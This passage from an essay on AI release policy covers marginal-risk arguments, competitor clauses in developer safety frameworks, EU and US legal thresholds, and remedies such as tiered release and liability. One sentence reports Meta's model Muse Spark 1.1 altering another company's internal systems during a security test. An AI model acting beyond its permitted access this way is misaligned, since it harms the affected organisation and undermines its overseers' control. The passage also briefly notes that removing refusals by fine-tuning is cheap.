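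Open weights make the baseline especially hard to lower because nobody can recall them. Developers can use one careless release as an excuse for years. The main way to reduce the risk again is to improve defences, for example by fixing software flaws or screening more DNA orders. The table leaves out such improvements, and if they come quickly enough, the total risk need not rise.

The total cap also has a drawback. Once five releases have used up the 0.5 points, a sixth developer's model may add nothing to what those five make possible. If the regulator measures every model against the world before AI, the sixth still exceeds the cap, and banning it protects nobody. The earlier developers keep the benefit of publishing first. That is hard on the sixth developer, but a regulator who always exempts the latest model is again measuring risk against a rising baseline.

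A developer can avoid some of the problems of a shifting baseline by reporting how its model compares with both non-AI sources and existing models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that traditional risk managers estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm before and after precautions, and that a shifting baseline can hide a rise in overall risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's risk reports now assess overall risk as well as marginal risk. A three-person company could hardly estimate the world's overall risk, but it could say whether it had compared its assistant with a textbook or with last month's models.

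### A dispute about three developers

*marginal risk is bs*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, dismisses the idea of marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. Its author imagines a biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory's work would not become acceptable if its staff learned that another laboratory was just as careless. The author also thinks that developers should agree not to build such systems, and that judging each developer by its added risk discourages this.

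The post also makes a numerical argument. There are only three to ten leading AI developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too. And if each of ten companies raises the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

A commenter replied that the division is wrong. In the commenter's example, each developer independently has an 80% chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability. Whoever gets there first determines what happens to the world, and has only a 10% chance of having made its AI safe. With n developers, the chance of disaster is

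0.9 × (1 − 0.2^n)

| Developers | Chance that anyone reaches the dangerous level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% |

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, less than a third of the total. Most of the danger comes from the first developer. The post's author accepted the correction and added a footnote saying that the original estimate was too high for two reasons. A second dangerous AI adds little risk if the first would have killed everyone anyway, and developers who use similar technology will tend to succeed or fail together. The footnote also says that more developers mean more competition, which might encourage risk-taking.

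The reply shows that one developer's marginal risk can be much smaller than its share of the total. It does not show that the third developer is justified in going ahead, and the commenter, who called the scenario terrible, did not claim that it was. With eight billion people alive, 2.88 percentage points of extinction risk amount to about 230 million expected deaths.

The example is also a poor guide to small developers, because it depends on the other developers being very likely to cause the disaster. If each developer's chance of reaching the dangerous level were 1% instead of 80%, the chance of disaster would be 0.90% with one developer, 1.79% with two and 2.67% with three. The third would then add almost exactly a third of the total, as the post had assumed. Small developers whose models carry separate small dangers are much closer to this case, so the correction does not justify neglecting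 those dangers.

Another objection in the comments was that laboratories justify their work by saying that they improve the odds, not that they add little risk. In the same example, suppose that the third developer has a 50% chance of making its AI safe, the other two still have 10%, and all three are equally likely to build it first. The chance of disaster falls from 86.4% to about 76% when the third developer joins. The post's author replied that the post was criticising the use of marginal risk in policy, not anyone's personal motives. This defence also works only for a developer that is safer than its rivals, so it can't justify dropping a safety test.

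### Rules that depend on what rivals do

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. This means a company might relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

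OpenAI's *updating our preparedness framework* (April 2025) included a clause that let the company change its safety requirements in response to a rival's release, under several conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would then announce any change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may not last.

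Meta's framework from February 2025 has a stricter test of causation. A model reaches the highest level of concern only if a catastrophe would not happen "without this particular model". If two companies published equally dangerous models, each could say that the catastrophe would have happened without its model, so neither model would reach that level.

Anthropic said in its May 2025 policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own addition to the risk would be small. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced that version, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also promises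 to act in line with the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version as current on 2 December.

These clauses are conditional replaceability arguments, and their conditions are hard to check. Companies seldom know exactly what a rival's model can do or how well its safeguards work. Even when they do, Williams and colleagues think relaxing safeguards could add to the danger. A terrorist may not know about the rival's model, may find it harder to use, or may make more progress by using both models. If the danger is bad medical advice, harm will increase simply because more people use a careless model.

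Williams and colleagues also contrast these clauses with a principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing one. Both rules depend on what already exists, but the transport standard can only improve, whereas a competitor clause can let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

Z.ai, a fairly small company, published GLM-5.2 without a safety framework, and a larger rival could cite that release as a reason to relax its own safeguards. A company that thinks its release changes nothing should therefore consider what other developers will use it to justify. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies may also count the models they expect rivals to release when judging how much risk they add, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

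### Where the law draws its lines

The European Union's AI Act normally requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the models. It waives both duties for developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The waiver does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open.

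Under the waiver, if the three colleagues' base model is open and below the threshold, its developer does not have to give them the information they would need to check it properly.

The colleagues' own duties depend on how much they change the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the colleagues train it on another 30 million. For a model of a given size, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so they use about 1/500,000 of the original computing power. They could do more than 160,000 times as much training before the rule applied to them.

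The computing power used to modify a model is a reasonable measure of how much ability the modification might add, but a bad measure of how much safety it removes, because a hobbyist can train away a model's refusals quickly and cheaply.

American states have set their thresholds higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is also aimed at large frontier developers and will require them to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

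Revenue is a poor guide to danger. Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million would have kept it out of California's top category in 2026, when it released the highly capable GLM-5.2. The three colleagues are even further below the revenue threshold. California counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The imaginary outbreak that killed 2,000 people would qualify, but SB 53 would have required nothing of the company that published the assistant.

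California's definition of catastrophic risk also contains a marginal-risk test. It excludes information that the public can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore argue that the information is already in a textbook, but not that another company's chatbot already provides it. New releases do not raise this baseline, at least until people post the chatbots' answers online.

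The US government has no comparable law, but in 2026 the Trump administration began a voluntary safety review about which it has disclosed little. In August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excluded open-weight models, after a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. He found the exclusion illogical. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's internal systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor. Publishing the weights would not make the successor any less likely to do the same.

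### Whether to exempt small developers

The best reason to exempt small developers is that a safety framework or an audit costs a company with 50 users nearly as much as one with 50 million. If the three colleagues had to pay $50,000 for outside testing before every release, they would probably stop publishing, and the biology students would lose a useful tool. Anthropic recommends independent oversight of the industry but says regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

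Exemptions also focus effort on the few models that most people use or build on. Even popular models differ so much in size that a rule strict enough for the largest would be far too strict for the smallest. *Beyond the Binary* found that some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were about 400 times the size of others.

The first argument against exemptions is that training a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time. If the computing power needed fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years, well below both California's threshold and the EU's. A threshold that exempts only weak models now would then exempt models as strong as today's best, and more teams could afford to train them.

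Legislators can also rely on the small-chance argument. They may see that a typical small developer poses a tiny risk and exempt the whole group without adding up its members' risks. If the exemption is a mistake, it is hard to correct, because legislators cannot recall weights that exempt developers have already published. Developers may also take an exemption to mean that they have no duty to test at all, even if legislators only meant to save them paperwork.

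It seems right to exempt most small developers from audits and safety frameworks, but revenue and computing power are the wrong criteria. A hobbyist who makes a Welsh poetry model and one who removes the refusals from a powerful new model look identical by both measures. Legal requirements could instead depend on what the base model can do and what the developer has changed. Anyone who weakens a capable model's refusals or adds specialist knowledge of pathogens could have to run a short safety test, while the hobbyist with the poetry model would be exempt.

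### Remedies aimed at the reasoning

Governments could place duties on the websites that host models. Each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe may be tiny, but a site that hosts all their models faces the combined risk, so it cannot argue that its chance is negligible. A host can also see which uploads derive from a strong base model or advertise that they never refuse requests.

MacCarthy would have the law ban open models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban through hosts such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. He compares the objection that criminals would ignore the ban to the one made against gun control. But each gun has to be manufactured, whereas one copy of a model can be duplicated for everyone. People can also share weights directly and run many models on ordinary computers, without a host or cloud company. MacCarthy's argument that a ban would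 make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary companies and users is more convincing. A ban would also stop people who misuse whatever is easiest to find.

The host would still have to decide which models to remove. MacCarthy cites a researcher who told an open-weight model without safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked it how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused dangerous requests, but not that its answer was correct or better than a textbook's. A host that removed every model that answered such questions would take down many harmless ones. Kapoor and colleagues suggest a narrower target for sexual images. They think it is too late to stop general image models from spreading, but feasible to remove versions tailored for abuse.

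Tiered release would address the developer's reasoning more directly. Under the scheme that Özcan and colleagues propose, more capable models would have to meet stricter conditions before publication, and developers might share the weights of the most dangerous ones only with verified users. A developer would then have to find out which tier its model belonged in. The tier would not depend on how many other teams publish similar models, so a developer could not change it by arguing that its own chance of building a dangerous model is small or that another team would release a similar one anyway.

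*Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can currently publish a model freely even if another would consider it too dangerous to release. Tiers would prevent this only if everyone used the same ones and somebody kept the boundaries fixed as models improved. Small developers would also need help deciding which tier their models belong in. Fine-tuning can move a model into a higher tier, and the three colleagues would need to run a test to find out whether it had.

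A shared evaluation service, run by a model host or a public institute, could automatically check whether each new adaptation of Qwen still refuses dangerous requests. If each check cost $5, testing 200 models a day would cost $365,000 a year, about as much as seven companies would pay for outside testing at $50,000 each. Developers could no longer cite cost or ignorance as an excuse, and they would have a result for their own model instead of a guess based on models in general.

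The test would have to be better than standard evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* reports that these often fail to detect when well-meaning users have accidentally weakened a model's safeguards during fine-tuning. A pass would also not show what a malicious person could turn the model into. Developers might treat a pass as permission to stop thinking about safety, which would be another way of leaving it to someone else. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that developers of open models say which safety measures they have taken and which they leave to the people who build on their work. An evaluation service could similarly list what it had not tested.

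Liability can weaken the replaceability argument. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each company could say that its precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. Under similar rules for AI, a developer could not avoid liability by arguing that nineteen others had released the same model.

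Such rules would not overcome the limits Shavell described, because a company with $1 million still cannot pay for a disaster. Compulsory insurance might work better with a shared evaluation service. An insurer cannot watch a small team, but it could read the service's results, refuse to cover a model that failed, and charge very little for a harmless one. Hobbyists who publish under false names would remain outside the scheme unless hosts demanded proof of insurance, which would probably also drive away some harmless developers.

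Liability could also discourage people from raising concerns. Williams et al. warn that a company which recognises a risk and later weakens its safeguards will find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. By the same reasoning, the colleague who asked for two more weeks has made the three-person company easier to sue, and the next team may decide it is safer not to ask. A law that names the required test would remove the advantage of staying silent, because a team that skipped the test would be just as liable if it had never thought about the danger.
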